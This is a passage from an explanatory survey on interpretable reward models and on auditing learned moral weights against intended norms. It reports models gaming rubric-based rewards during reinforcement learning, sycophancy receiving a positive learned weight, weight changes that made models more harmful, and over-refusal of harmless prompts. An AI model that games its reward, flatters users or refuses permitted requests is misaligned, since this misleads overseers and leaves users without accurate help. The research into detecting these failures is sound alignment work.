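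The result also depends heavily on the grader. On 518 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Even at 93.6% accuracy, if a reward used 15 propositions and the errors were independent, the grader would get all 15 right for only 37% of answers.

Language models trained with these rewards scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety with usefulness. Models trained on human safety ratings scored 91.7, and those trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8. OpenAI writes in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4. It also warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a biased grader's errors.

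### Weights derived from Claude's constitution

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to make the whole reward readable. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution, a long document on how its Claude models should behave, into 329 rubric items. About 60% of the items concern being helpful or avoiding harm, and the rest cover matters such as honesty, human oversight and moral judgement.

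Each item describes a single behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it. Excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback are therefore separate items. Arguments for liberal and for conservative positions are also separate items, so the reward can differ between an answer that develops both sides and one that develops neither.

Only 89 of the 329 items received weights, so the other 240 have no effect on the reward. The researchers kept an item if, in at least one experiment, its scores varied at least about as much as those of a yes-or-no item that is true of one answer in ten. They also kept every item they planned to adjust. An item about secrecy that protects an abuser would probably have been dropped too, since the situation is rare, but here an auditor could at least see from the full list that somebody had considered it.

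The researchers fitted the weights separately for three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model read the constitution and several answers to a prompt, picked the best answer, then picked the best of those remaining, and so on until it had ranked them all. The same model scored every answer on the 89 items. A Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings, then connected the scores to the choices. If $\phi(y)$ is the list of scores for answer *y* and β the list of weights, the probability of picking *y* from the answers still available is

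$$P(y) = \frac{e^{\beta\cdot\phi(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\beta\cdot\phi(y')}}.$$

If three answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the first has a 0.51 probability of being ranked top, and the second then has a 0.62 probability of being ranked above the third. Fitting finds the weights that make the observed rankings most probable.

Each model's 89 weights were fitted to about 800 rankings. Related items such as "breaks a confidence" and "damages trust" can overlap, so some individual weights may be much less certain than their combined weight. No person ranked the answers, so the weights describe how one language model applies the constitution. If that model fails to recognise a harm, it will miss it in both the scoring and the ranking, and the error would not show in the fit.

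### What changing a weight does

To test whether the weights could steer a language model's behaviour, Gaebler and colleagues changed only a few of them. Each training prompt had a fixed pool of two to nine candidate answers, depending on the task. They selected the answer with the highest reward under the new weights, trained the model to imitate the selected answers, and tested it on prompts it had not seen.

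The political experiment raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. All three models moved towards conservative positions. Training covered 18 topics, and the shift also appeared on seven others, including abortion, guns and climate. Gemma and Qwen could reach or pass both ends of the range of political positions that existing models cover.

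The second experiment used requests where the more helpful answer was also the less safe one. Raising the weights on four helpfulness items made the models more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request left out of training. The weights on the harm items had not changed, so an auditor who compared only those weights would miss that the models had become more dangerous.

Side effects on other behaviour were modest. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but rewarding helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially a Gemma model with strong conservative weights. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable across weight settings, although some fine-tuned models did worse than the originals.

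### A positive weight on sycophancy

Sycophancy means changing one's judgement to suit the listener. The first version of the sycophancy item looked for signs such as praise, but praise can be deserved, as when a poem is good. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the model, and checks whether the model's judgement has changed. This builds a contrasting case into the predicate but requires running the model again.

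The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, although all three models had read the same text. A conventional preference model trained on Gemma's rankings might well have learned the same tendency, but it would have no list of readable weights where someone could find it.

Gaebler and colleagues corrected the reward by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy. They added an equal penalty for shifting away from the user's view, which they call "performative independence", so that the model would not learn to disagree for show. They then asked each trained model to rate the same text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. The corrected reward substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training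 used poems and mathematical solutions, and the improvement carried over to written arguments.

Some difference remained even at the strongest setting, which selected the least sycophantic answer before considering anything else. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of it to grading error. If the grader wrongly gives a flattering answer a low sycophancy score, a larger penalty makes that answer more likely to be chosen. They suggest averaging several gradings.

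They also fitted a version with sign constraints, in which desirable behaviours cannot have negative weights and undesirable ones cannot have positive weights. The two political items were exempt. The results were similar, and the constraints would stop an unnoticed preference for flattery from entering the reward. But like the constraint on "breaks a confidence" in the clinic example, they can hide a problem. Readers would not learn that Gemma's rankings had favoured sycophancy unless the researchers also published the unconstrained weights.

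### Keeping a bias out of the reward

A rubric can also block a bias by having no item that expresses it. One of Gaebler and colleagues' items records whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently because of a characteristic such as gender. The item doesn't record who benefits, so no weight on it can favour "nurse for women, mechanic for men" over the reverse.

The test used pairs of jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Preferences for recommending the less stereotypical job were flipped with a probability that rose in steps from 0 to 1, until every preference favoured the stereotypical job. When opaque reward models learned from these labels and selected the training answers, GPT-OSS gave many more stereotypical recommendations as the bias increased. The same happened with film recommendations, which were not part of training. With the rubric-based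 reward, the recommendations changed little, with or without sign constraints. Gemma and Qwen gave similar results.

The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because its weights were fitted to the biased job preferences together with unbiased rankings from the other three experiments, while the opaque models had only job preferences at this stage of training. A stereotype could still enter the reward through other items that correlate with it. The protection works by limiting what the reward can learn, so it excludes good reasons missing from the list as effectively as bad ones.

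### Labels that anyone can recompute

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, by Lyu and Rahmani (2026), describes Symbolic Preference Labeling, a method with no weights. A language model fills in a form about each prompt and answer. Six entries describe the prompt, including its topic and whether it asks for actionable steps, and four describe the answer, including whether it is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules turn the entries into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance (4), justified refusal (3), partial compliance (2), unjustified refusal (1) and harmful compliance (0). The answer with the higher verdict becomes the preferred one in the training data.

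Anyone can recompute a label without rerunning the language model, because the form, the rules and the ranking are recorded. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tested all 25 pairs of rules with different verdicts and confirmed that no two rules can give conflicting verdicts on the same form. The researchers also ran through all 5,120 ways to fill in the form and found 476 that no rule covers. Working through the rules shows that 384 of these involve topics outside the scheme, such as gambling. The other 92 involve a sensitive topic with no stated educational, historical or fictional purpose and no request for instructions. A substantive answer to a plain factual question about self-harm therefore gets no verdict.

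None of these checks can detect a wrong entry. Suppose a student writing an essay asks why two cleaning products are dangerous together, and the training data contain an explanation and a refusal. The prompt doesn't ask for steps or a method. The table shows what happens if the language model wrongly records that the prompt asks for steps.

| "Asks for actionable steps" | Explanation | Refusal | Preferred answer |
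|---|---|---|---|
| False (correct) | Helpful compliance (4) | Unjustified refusal (1) | Explanation |
| True (wrong) | Harmful compliance (0) | Justified refusal (3) | Refusal |

One wrong entry in the file reverses the label. Recomputing the label from the file gives the same wrong result every time, and the solver's proof that the rules are consistent remains valid.

The error in this example is common. Lyu and Rahmani compared the language model's entries with the majority view of six people on 200 prompts. The entry for "asks for actionable steps" matched in 76% of usable cases, and all 43 mistakes were in the direction shown in the table. The entry for whether the prompt is framed as a request for knowledge matched in 78%, and the entry for fictional framing matched every time. The researchers did not measure how often such mistakes change a final label. They repeated the prompt entries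 with two other language models; one change reversed 46 of the 465 labels used in training, and the other reversed 40.

The language model filled in a valid form for 192 of the 200 prompts. For the other eight, it wrote a refusal or a message of support. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful requests about self-harm, so the success rate was 96% overall but only 64% in this group, where a good label arguably matters most.

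Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma-4-12B on the 465 labelled pairs with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred answers without building a separate reward model. They measured refusals on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts. The last row of the table shows a control trained on the same pairs with labels from an earlier version of the method. In that version, the language model filled in the prompt's entries again for each answer, and it gave two different descriptions of the same prompt for 291 of the original 481 pairs.

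| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Trained on labels with one description per prompt | 40.82% | 84.98% |
| Trained on the earlier labels | 43.81% | 84.74% |

The two sets of labels differed on 65 pairs, which was enough to lower refusals of harmless prompts by about three percentage points. That is an improvement, but the trained model also refused slightly fewer toxic prompts. The detector searched only the first 400 characters for refusal phrases, so the results don't show whether the remaining answers were helpful or safe.

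### Concepts and features that training finds

In the concept bottleneck reward models of Laguna and colleagues, the weights change with the prompt but not with the answer. An auditor can therefore list the ten weights for a given prompt, and they will apply to every reply the system might compare. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels by judging which of two answers was more honest, safer and so on, so high concept accuracy means that the model agrees with GPT-4o.

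Sparse autoencoders remove the need to choose concepts in advance. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to express a language model's activity halfway through its layers as a combination of a few active features out of tens of thousands. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. GPT-4o then named the features based on passages that activate them.

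The feature names raise the same doubts as predicate names. GPT-4o linked feature 60427, which has a positive weight, to communication, privacy and ethical considerations. The passages that activate it include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An auditor who saw only the label "ethical considerations" would think that ethical content raises the reward, but polite closing lines may raise it too.

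Zhang and colleagues also edited a weight directly, multiplying the one for the feature most associated with safety. The scores of preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. The experiment showed control over the reward, but not over a language model trained with it.

| System | Source of the behaviours | How the scores combine | What remains opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
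| Rule-Based Rewards | OpenAI's safety policies | A fitted sum, added to another reward | The helpfulness reward and the grader |
| Constitution-based rubric | Claude's constitution | A fitted sum of 89 scores | The grader |
| Symbolic Preference Labeling | Attributes chosen by researchers | Eight fixed rules and a ranking | How the language model fills in the form |
| Concept bottleneck reward model | Ten concepts chosen by researchers | A sum with weights that depend on the prompt | The networks that compute scores and weights |
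| Sparse-autoencoder reward model | Features found by training | A fitted sum of active features | Whether the names fit the features |

Readable rewards don't seem to be much less accurate than opaque ones. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, Zhang and colleagues' largest readable model scored 73.6, and the best opaque models in their comparison scored 71.8 to 72.5. Their two smaller readable models scored only 62.5 and 64.2. Gaebler and colleagues compared rankings instead of accuracy. On helpfulness and harm, their rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with opaque reward models about as closely as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was weaker on the other tasks and for GPT-OSS, which had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. They note that agreement is not necessarily good, since opaque models can also reward sycophancy.

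Adding readable features to an opaque model can also help it separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four signals to models that score text: length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. The best result on a measure of this separation was 0.84, compared with less than 0.74 for models using text alone. But the four signals interact with the opaque text representation, so their weights explain only part of any score.

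### When models learn to exploit the rubric

A reward that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may still fail when it is used to train a model. Selecting from a small pool is a weak test, since the pool may contain no answer that exploits the reward's weaknesses. Over hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and shifts towards those that scored well, so it can find high-scoring answers that nobody anticipated. Gaebler and colleagues used only fixed pools and leave open whether their rewards would remain accurate during reinforcement learning.

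Mild selection can work well. In a test reported in *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), one model wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks without seeing the rubric, and a grader picked the answer that scored highest on it. A separate check found honesty violations in 27.8% of the selected answers, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. In the 13 tasks where at least one of the five answers was honest, the grader never picked a dishonest one.

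Reinforcement learning gave much worse results in a study of medical and scientific questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one grader and checked its answers with a panel of three stronger ones. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric items that the training grader newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel graders rejected. With a weak training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong training grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

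A better grader did not solve the problem, because the rubric left things out. Frontier models judging with the rubric preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same kind of judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list what it should mention.

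*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to the weighted sum. After training on medical rubrics, a small Qwen model's score on ordinary rubric items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by doctors and not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One of them required the response not to bury the referral in verbose text.

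A sum permits this because easy items can make up for missing a crucial one. Suppose a reward gives 1.5 for keeping a confidence and 0.5 each for acknowledging the user's feelings, explaining the reasoning, suggesting alternatives and offering further help. A reply that breaks the confidence but does the other four things scores 2.0, while a brief reply that only keeps the confidence scores 1.5. Someone reading the weights would see that confidentiality counts three times as much as any other item, but might not think to add up the smaller ones. As noted earlier, only a sum lets lesser reasons accumulate, and the model being trained can freely add them to its answers.

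The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to sort the criteria into a few groups and give credit for a group only if everything in it holds. For group *k* with total weight $W_k$ and criteria $q_i$ that are each 0 or 1, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

The method also gives each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. With both changes, the score on the doctors' criteria was 36.8 instead of 26.0, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The ordinary rubric score rose too. Grouping alone, with the wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria.

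Grouping criteria restores the AND that was lost in summing them, but it also brings back some of the difficulties of soft logic. If three criteria in a group each hold half the time, independently, satisfying the fourth earns on average only an eighth of the group's weight, so the training signal for improving on it is weak. An auditor also sees less, because the grader reads a description of the whole group and returns a single verdict. Graders are unreliable at judging several conditions together. The most common grading failure that Mahmoud and colleagues found, at 33% of those they analysed, was crediting a two-part criterion when only one part held. Scoring each criterion separately and multiplying the verdicts would at least let people check how the AND was applied.

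Exploitation isn't inevitable either. When two judges compared trained and untrained models without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine but strongly preferred the trained one in writing. In science, one judge preferred the trained model almost every time and the other preferred the untrained model 90% of the time, so an audit's result can depend heavily on the choice of judge.

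### Auditing the reward and auditing the model

Even a perfect reward is a poor description of the model trained on it. For example, when the assistant's original weights score disclosure 0.5 above silence, the formula used as a decision rule gives disclosure a probability of 0.62. If the formula is instead used to select the top-scoring answers for training, as Gaebler and colleagues used theirs, disclosure is selected every time, however small its lead. The language model then learns from data in which every answer to such a case discloses. A committee that approved the weights as a mild lean towards disclosure would have approved a model that almost always discloses in these cases.

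The trained model also has no weight for "breaks a confidence" that anyone could look up. An audit therefore needs two sets of checks.

| Question | Check on the reward | Check on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Does a broken confidence count against an answer? | Read the weight and score pairs of answers that differ only in this respect | Give the model new cases and count how often it discloses |
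| Does the grader recognise a broken confidence? | Compare its scores with people's labels | Have people read the trained model's highest-scoring answers |
| Is an important behaviour missing? | List the items without weights and ask what the rubric omits | Have judges without the rubric compare the model with its untrained version |

An auditor can find some problems in the reward before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. An auditor could do the same with the disclosure assistant by adding polite filler to a reply and removing the sentence that protects the secret.

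Checks on the model should start during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a procedure in which the training grader and a stronger model from a different family both score the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps. A widening gap between their scores is a warning that the model is learning to exploit the training grader. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) test whether such warnings work by planting known biases in a grader, so that they can identify when the model starts to exploit them.

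Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it gave those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities should move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, it stopped improving around the time the panel's scores did, while the training reward kept rising.

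Lyu and Rahmani's model refused 86% of toxic prompts before it was trained on any of their labels, and 85% afterward. Without the untrained model as a baseline, a reader might wrongly credit the eight rules for the trained model's refusal rate.

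## Comparing the learned weights with the norms people intended

Suppose the disclosure assistant has passed every check so far. Its rules match its decisions, its weights are unique, its predicates fit their names, and it handles new cases. Its weights of 2.0 and 1.5 then accurately describe the verdicts it learned from. A hospital that wants to use it still has to find out whether those verdicts follow the hospital's own norm, which depends largely on who or what supplied them.

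### Where the labels come from

| Source | Example | What a fitted weight describes | How it can miss the intended norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert verdicts | The ethicists behind GenEth | How a few specialists judged a few cases | The specialists may share a school of thought |
| Public judgements | Ratings of people who jump a queue | How the people who took part judged | They may answer quickly or differ from those the system affects |
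| Behaviour | Recordings of drivers | What people did under everyday pressures | People often do things they think are wrong |
| AI feedback | Gemma's rankings of answers | How one language model applied a text | The model has biases of its own |

Researchers often use the same labels for training and grading, which hides any difference from the intended norm. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected people's ratings of short descriptions of actions. At each of 1,000 steps, a learning agent chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to its human rating. The researchers counted how often the agent picked an action with a morality score below 50. This is a sensible way to study how quickly and safely an agent learns, but if the raters were wrong about an action, an agent that copied their mistake would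 get a better grade than one that avoided it.

### What drivers do and what they ought to do

Behaviour is a tempting source because there is so much of it. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learned driving rules from recordings of people driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas. It is a differentiable logic learner in the full sense, although its rules are about traffic. A separate planner proposes 15 paths for the car, and the learned rules score them and pick one.

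The researchers supplied 63 predicates about road conditions and 20 about the car's actions, each with a value from −1 (false) to 1 (true). Temporal logic adds "always", which takes a predicate's lowest value over the plan, and "eventually", which takes its highest. Training determines which of these operators to use, which predicates to negate and whether to join the results with AND or OR. It also adjusts the predicates' thresholds, such as how hard a car may brake before the ride becomes uncomfortable. A program then keeps the highest-weighted option for each choice and simplifies the result, which gave 124 rules.

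Every recording counts as good driving, so the learner has no examples of bad driving. It could give all the recordings a perfect score with a trivial rule such as "the car is in its lane or it is not". To prevent this, Xiong and colleagues tighten the thresholds slightly at each step and give AND a small advantage over OR. In a test on following other cars, all the learned rules were trivial if either measure was missing, and none were trivial with suitable settings of both. Only the recordings limit the tightening, so the final thresholds depend on how the recorded drivers behaved.

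Learning the limits worked well for comfort, where drivers' behavior roughly matches passengers' preferences. The learned limit on forward acceleration was 1.10, compared with 1.23 in an earlier user study, and the limits for braking and turning were also close on average.

One rule learned in almost every experiment is that if the car exceeds the speed limit, it eventually overtakes. Xiong and colleagues treat this as a reasonable exception to the limit, but in most places the law doesn't. The rule may well be true of the recorded drivers. When it is used for scoring, however, a plan may break the limit as long as the car passes somebody within the plan's four seconds, so a speeding car can improve its score by overtaking.

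In scenarios where overtaking was rare, the same rule was sometimes learned as a plain requirement to keep to the limit. The recordings contained few chances to break the limit, but an auditor might conclude instead that drivers take it more seriously in those scenarios.

The researchers tested the rules in simulated driving, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines safety, compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. The system had access to the paths the other cars would take in the next four seconds.

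| Scoring method | Other cars follow their recorded paths | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Expert rules | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The learned rules therefore choose slightly better plans than rules written by experts, and much better ones than an opaque scorer. But a combined score doesn't show whether the overtaking exception is acceptable, because a plan can offset slightly lower compliance with more progress. Sulc could count violations in the traffic experiment because the hidden norm was written down. For FLoRA, somebody would have to decide which of the 124 rules are duties and which are only habits.

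### Sixty raters against forty

Even if every rater judges sincerely and carefully, the fitted weights may describe nobody. Suppose 100 raters judge a case in which a preventable harm and a confidence are both fully at stake. Sixty of them always put preventing harm first, and 40 always put confidentiality first. The best-fitting weights then satisfy

$$\sigma(w_h - w_c) = 0.60, \qquad w_h - w_c = \ln\frac{60}{40} = 0.41.$$

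In one person, a difference of 0.41 would mean near indifference, but none of these raters is indifferent. A hundred people who all found the choice difficult and each picked disclosure 60% of the time would have produced the same weights. The sign also depends on whom the company happened to recruit. With 45 raters of the first kind and 55 of the second, the difference would be −0.20, and confidentiality would appear to come first.

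The easy cases make matters worse because their unanimous verdicts push both weights up for as long as training continues, while the difference between them stays at 0.41. All 100 raters disclose when only a harm is at stake, and all stay silent when only a confidence is. If harm and confidence are each strictly true or false in every training case, training might stop with a harm weight of 20.41 and a confidence weight of 20. Suppose a new case has a harm of 0.9 and a confidence of 1. The score is 20.41 × 0.9 − 20 = −1.63, so the assistant discloses with a probability of only 0.16, although 60 of the 100 raters would still disclose.

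To detect a split like this, the company has to record who gave each verdict. If each rater judges ten such cases, the committed raters will give the same answer every time. A rater with a 60% chance of choosing disclosure in each case would give ten identical answers only 0.6% of the time. Without the raters' identities, no number of these verdicts can show whether the raters disagree with each other or are each undecided.

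### What to do when raters are divided

The table compares four remedies for the case in which both considerations are fully at stake.

| Remedy | What the assistant does | Raters who agree with it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each group | Follows the group of the person asking | All of them, for their own requests |
| A mixture that draws decisions at random | Discloses 60% of the time | 52% on average |
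| Majority vote | Always discloses | 60% |
| Decision by a responsible body | Whatever the body has decided | 60% or 40% |

Giving each group separate weights has worked reasonably well on real choices about train journeys. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used data from 388 people in Switzerland who each chose between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed people care about time, cost and comfort. Their algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, refits each group's weights and repeats both steps.

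With one set of weights for everybody, comfort received almost all the weight, and the model matched 80.7% of choices. With a separate set for each of three groups, it matched 84.5%. About 262 people chose mainly by comfort, 88 by time and 38 by cost. Someone who saw only the single set of weights would have concluded that cost hardly mattered to anyone. The groups also make sense, since business travellers were unusually common in the time group and shoppers in the cost group, although the algorithm had no information about why people were travelling.

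The high weight on comfort may have another cause, though. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if its trains ran more often and it needed fewer changes. In 28% of comparisons, neither route was better on both counts, so the definition didn't settle which was more comfortable, and the model could learn whichever answer best fit people's choices. An opaque model without such definitions matched 96.4% of choices, but its outputs no longer corresponded to time, cost or comfort.

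Someone also has to choose the number of groups. The algorithm always used as many as it was allowed, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three, even though two scored better on their index, which rewards distinct groups.

A follow-up paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to sequences of actions. It uses two simulated societies whose weights the researchers know. One has 15 firefighters, with five ways of weighing professional practice against saving lives by any means. The other has 28 drivers, with 14 ways of weighing arrival, safety and comfort. The agents compare pairs of action sequences, first on each value separately and then overall. The algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value, a set of weights for each group, and a policy, or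 way of acting, that suits those weights. During training, the agents keep comparing behaviour that the current policies produce, because comparisons collected in advance may not cover it.

On comparisons held back from training, the new method matched 96.8% of the firefighters' overall preferences, and the 2025 method, which uses no further questions, matched 91.5%. For the drivers, the figures were 90.8% and 77.1%. The new method found four or five groups of firefighters when there were five, but only four to six groups of drivers when there were 14. It could still predict most preferences because similar weights usually lead to similar choices.

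The merged groups should concern an auditor because merging can hide a minority. Each set of driving weights belonged to just two drivers, and the method deliberately favours a few clearly different groups. The simulated agents were also easier to model than people because they all used weighted sums and agreed on what the values meant. Raters with strict priorities, like the 60 and the 40, would not fit that description.

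The main problem with using separate weights for the disclosure assistant is moral. A traveller who prefers cheap trains bears the consequences of that choice, but when someone asks the assistant about a secret, the consequences fall on the person who confided it and the person in danger, who may belong to different groups. Following the weights of whoever is asking would be unfair to both.

**A mixture** keeps the groups in one model and weights each by its size. Suppose the first group has weights of 10 for harm and 5 for confidentiality, and the second has the reverse. For a harm of 0.9, the mixture gives

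$$0.6\,\sigma(9 - 5) + 0.4\,\sigma(4.5 - 10) = 0.59,$$

which is much closer to the raters' actual verdicts than the 0.16 from a single set of weights. This makes mixtures good for forecasting what raters will say. They are less good for deciding. If the assistant discloses at random 60% of the time, it agrees with the first group in 60% of cases and with the second in 40%, which averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. It also treats identical cases differently.

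Voting at least gives consistent results here, but it overrules the same 40 people every time. With three considerations, the results may not be consistent. Suppose a third of the raters rank harm first, then confidentiality, then honesty. Another third rank confidentiality first, then honesty, then harm, and the rest rank honesty first, then harm, then confidentiality. Two thirds then put harm above confidentiality, two thirds put confidentiality above honesty, and two thirds put honesty above harm. No set of weights can reproduce all three majorities.

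**A stated decision** sets the norm without arithmetic. For example, a hospital's ethics committee might rule that staff may break confidentiality only to prevent serious harm to an identifiable person. The committee may be mistaken, and it may overrule most of the raters, but patients know who made the rule and whom to ask to change it. This seems the best of the four options for decisions that affect third parties, provided that the committee first sees how the raters are divided, which group weights show well.

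### A procedure for judging agreement

Once there is a stated norm, the company can check the learned weights against it. It should first test whether its method can recover a norm at all. To do this, it chooses a set of weights, uses them to label its cases, trains on those labels and compares the learned weights with the ones it chose.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They gave simulated firefighters six pairs of weights on professionalism and saving lives. Their algorithm then adjusted its own weights until a firefighter who used them would take each action in each situation as often as the original did. It recovered every weight to within 0.002, even though it also had to learn what the two values meant.

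A simulation of route choice in Shanghai gave a less clear result. In one run, the researchers set the true weights to 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the algorithm returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The learned weights still led to the same routes, apart from ties, because roads that save fuel tend to save time as well. Someone reading the learned weights would wrongly conclude that this traveller cared about sustainability, and comparing routes on that network would not have revealed the mistake. Both tests were also easier than a real audit, because the algorithm received the exact frequency of every action instead of a sample of observed behaviour.

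The company behind the disclosure assistant should plant more than one kind of norm. Weights of 2.0 and 1.5 test whether the learner recovers a norm it can express. A strict priority order, or a population split 60 to 40, shows what weights it learns when it can't express the norm. If the planted split produces a difference of 0.41 between the weights, everyone will know not to interpret the same difference from real raters as indifference. The company should plant these norms in the text of its cases, so that the test also covers the network that computes the predicates.

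Before anyone fits the real labels, the people responsible for the norm should write down which sign they expect each weight to have and which considerations should outweigh others. Once they have seen the weights, it is too easy to justify any result. They should use these expectations to check the weights, not to constrain them, because a sign constraint would have hidden the positive weight on sycophancy that Gemma's rankings produced.

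The committee should state its priorities as verdicts on cases instead of as an order of weights, because the heavier consideration can still lose. For example, preventing harm loses when a harm of 0.7 is weighed against a fully broken confidence. The same people should then judge pairs of cases that differ in one consideration, without seeing the assistant's answers. If their verdicts agree with the committee's written norm and the assistant's decisions don't, the weights or the predicates are at fault. If their verdicts contradict the norm, the committee has to resolve the conflict first, because the assistant cannot match both.

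### Can people predict a system from its weights?

The last step is to show the weights to people who did not build the system and ask them to predict its decisions. If they can't, a committee that approves the weights doesn't know what decisions it is approving.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with help from a weighted sum, the same kind of formula the disclosure assistant uses. The formula used either two features of an apartment or all eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. People who saw two weights were the best at predicting the formula's output, which is encouraging for an assistant with two rules. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights did worst, which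 is much less encouraging for the 89 weights of the rubric based on Claude's constitution.

Visible weights also made people worse at noticing serious mistakes. The formula greatly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and participants who could see the weights were less likely to correct it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, since the difference almost disappeared when they told participants that these apartments were unusual. People who saw the weights also corrected the mistakes better in an experiment where they first made their own estimate. An ethics committee could likewise judge each case before looking at the weights and have the software flag rare combinations of predicates.

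Logical rules can be harder to follow than weighted sums. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules in temporal logic, the family of languages FLoRA also uses. Each participant saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a set of rules for the blue team's robots, and had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who approved everything would have scored about 50%.

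Participants tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed the blue team to lose. Wrongly approving a rule is the more dangerous mistake. Familiarity with formal logic helped somewhat, but those who had it were especially prone to overconfidence. The study found no significant benefit from replacing the formulas with English text or decision trees. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that describe such rules as interpretable, and none of the papers had tested the claim on people other than the authors. Xiong and colleagues likewise tested their 124 rules in simulation and not on readers.

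A fair test of the disclosure assistant would ask two groups of outsiders to predict its decisions in new cases. One group would see the weights and the formula, and the other would see only a sample of past decisions. The weights are useful to the extent that the first group predicts better. About half the new cases should be ones where the assistant departs from the written norm. Otherwise, outsiders could score well by assuming that it always follows the norm.

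### When the weights and the norm disagree

Suppose the hospital's written norm allows disclosure only for serious harm, but weights fitted to its staff's verdicts lead to disclosure for moderate harm too. The staff may have made mistakes because they hurried, because the stories were all told from the point of view of the person in danger, or because they feared blame if something went wrong. If so, the hospital should correct the labels and keep the norm, just as a city wouldn't raise a speed limit merely because recordings show drivers ignoring it.

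But the staff may also have noticed something that the committee missed when it wrote the norm. Committees write norms in advance, with a few typical cases in mind, while raters see the details of each case. A particularist would expect any short list of rules to fail somewhere. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people should revise their principles and their judgements about cases in light of each other until the two fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. If Rawls is right, a hospital that automatically changes its labels to match the norm discards some of its best evidence about whether the norm is sound.

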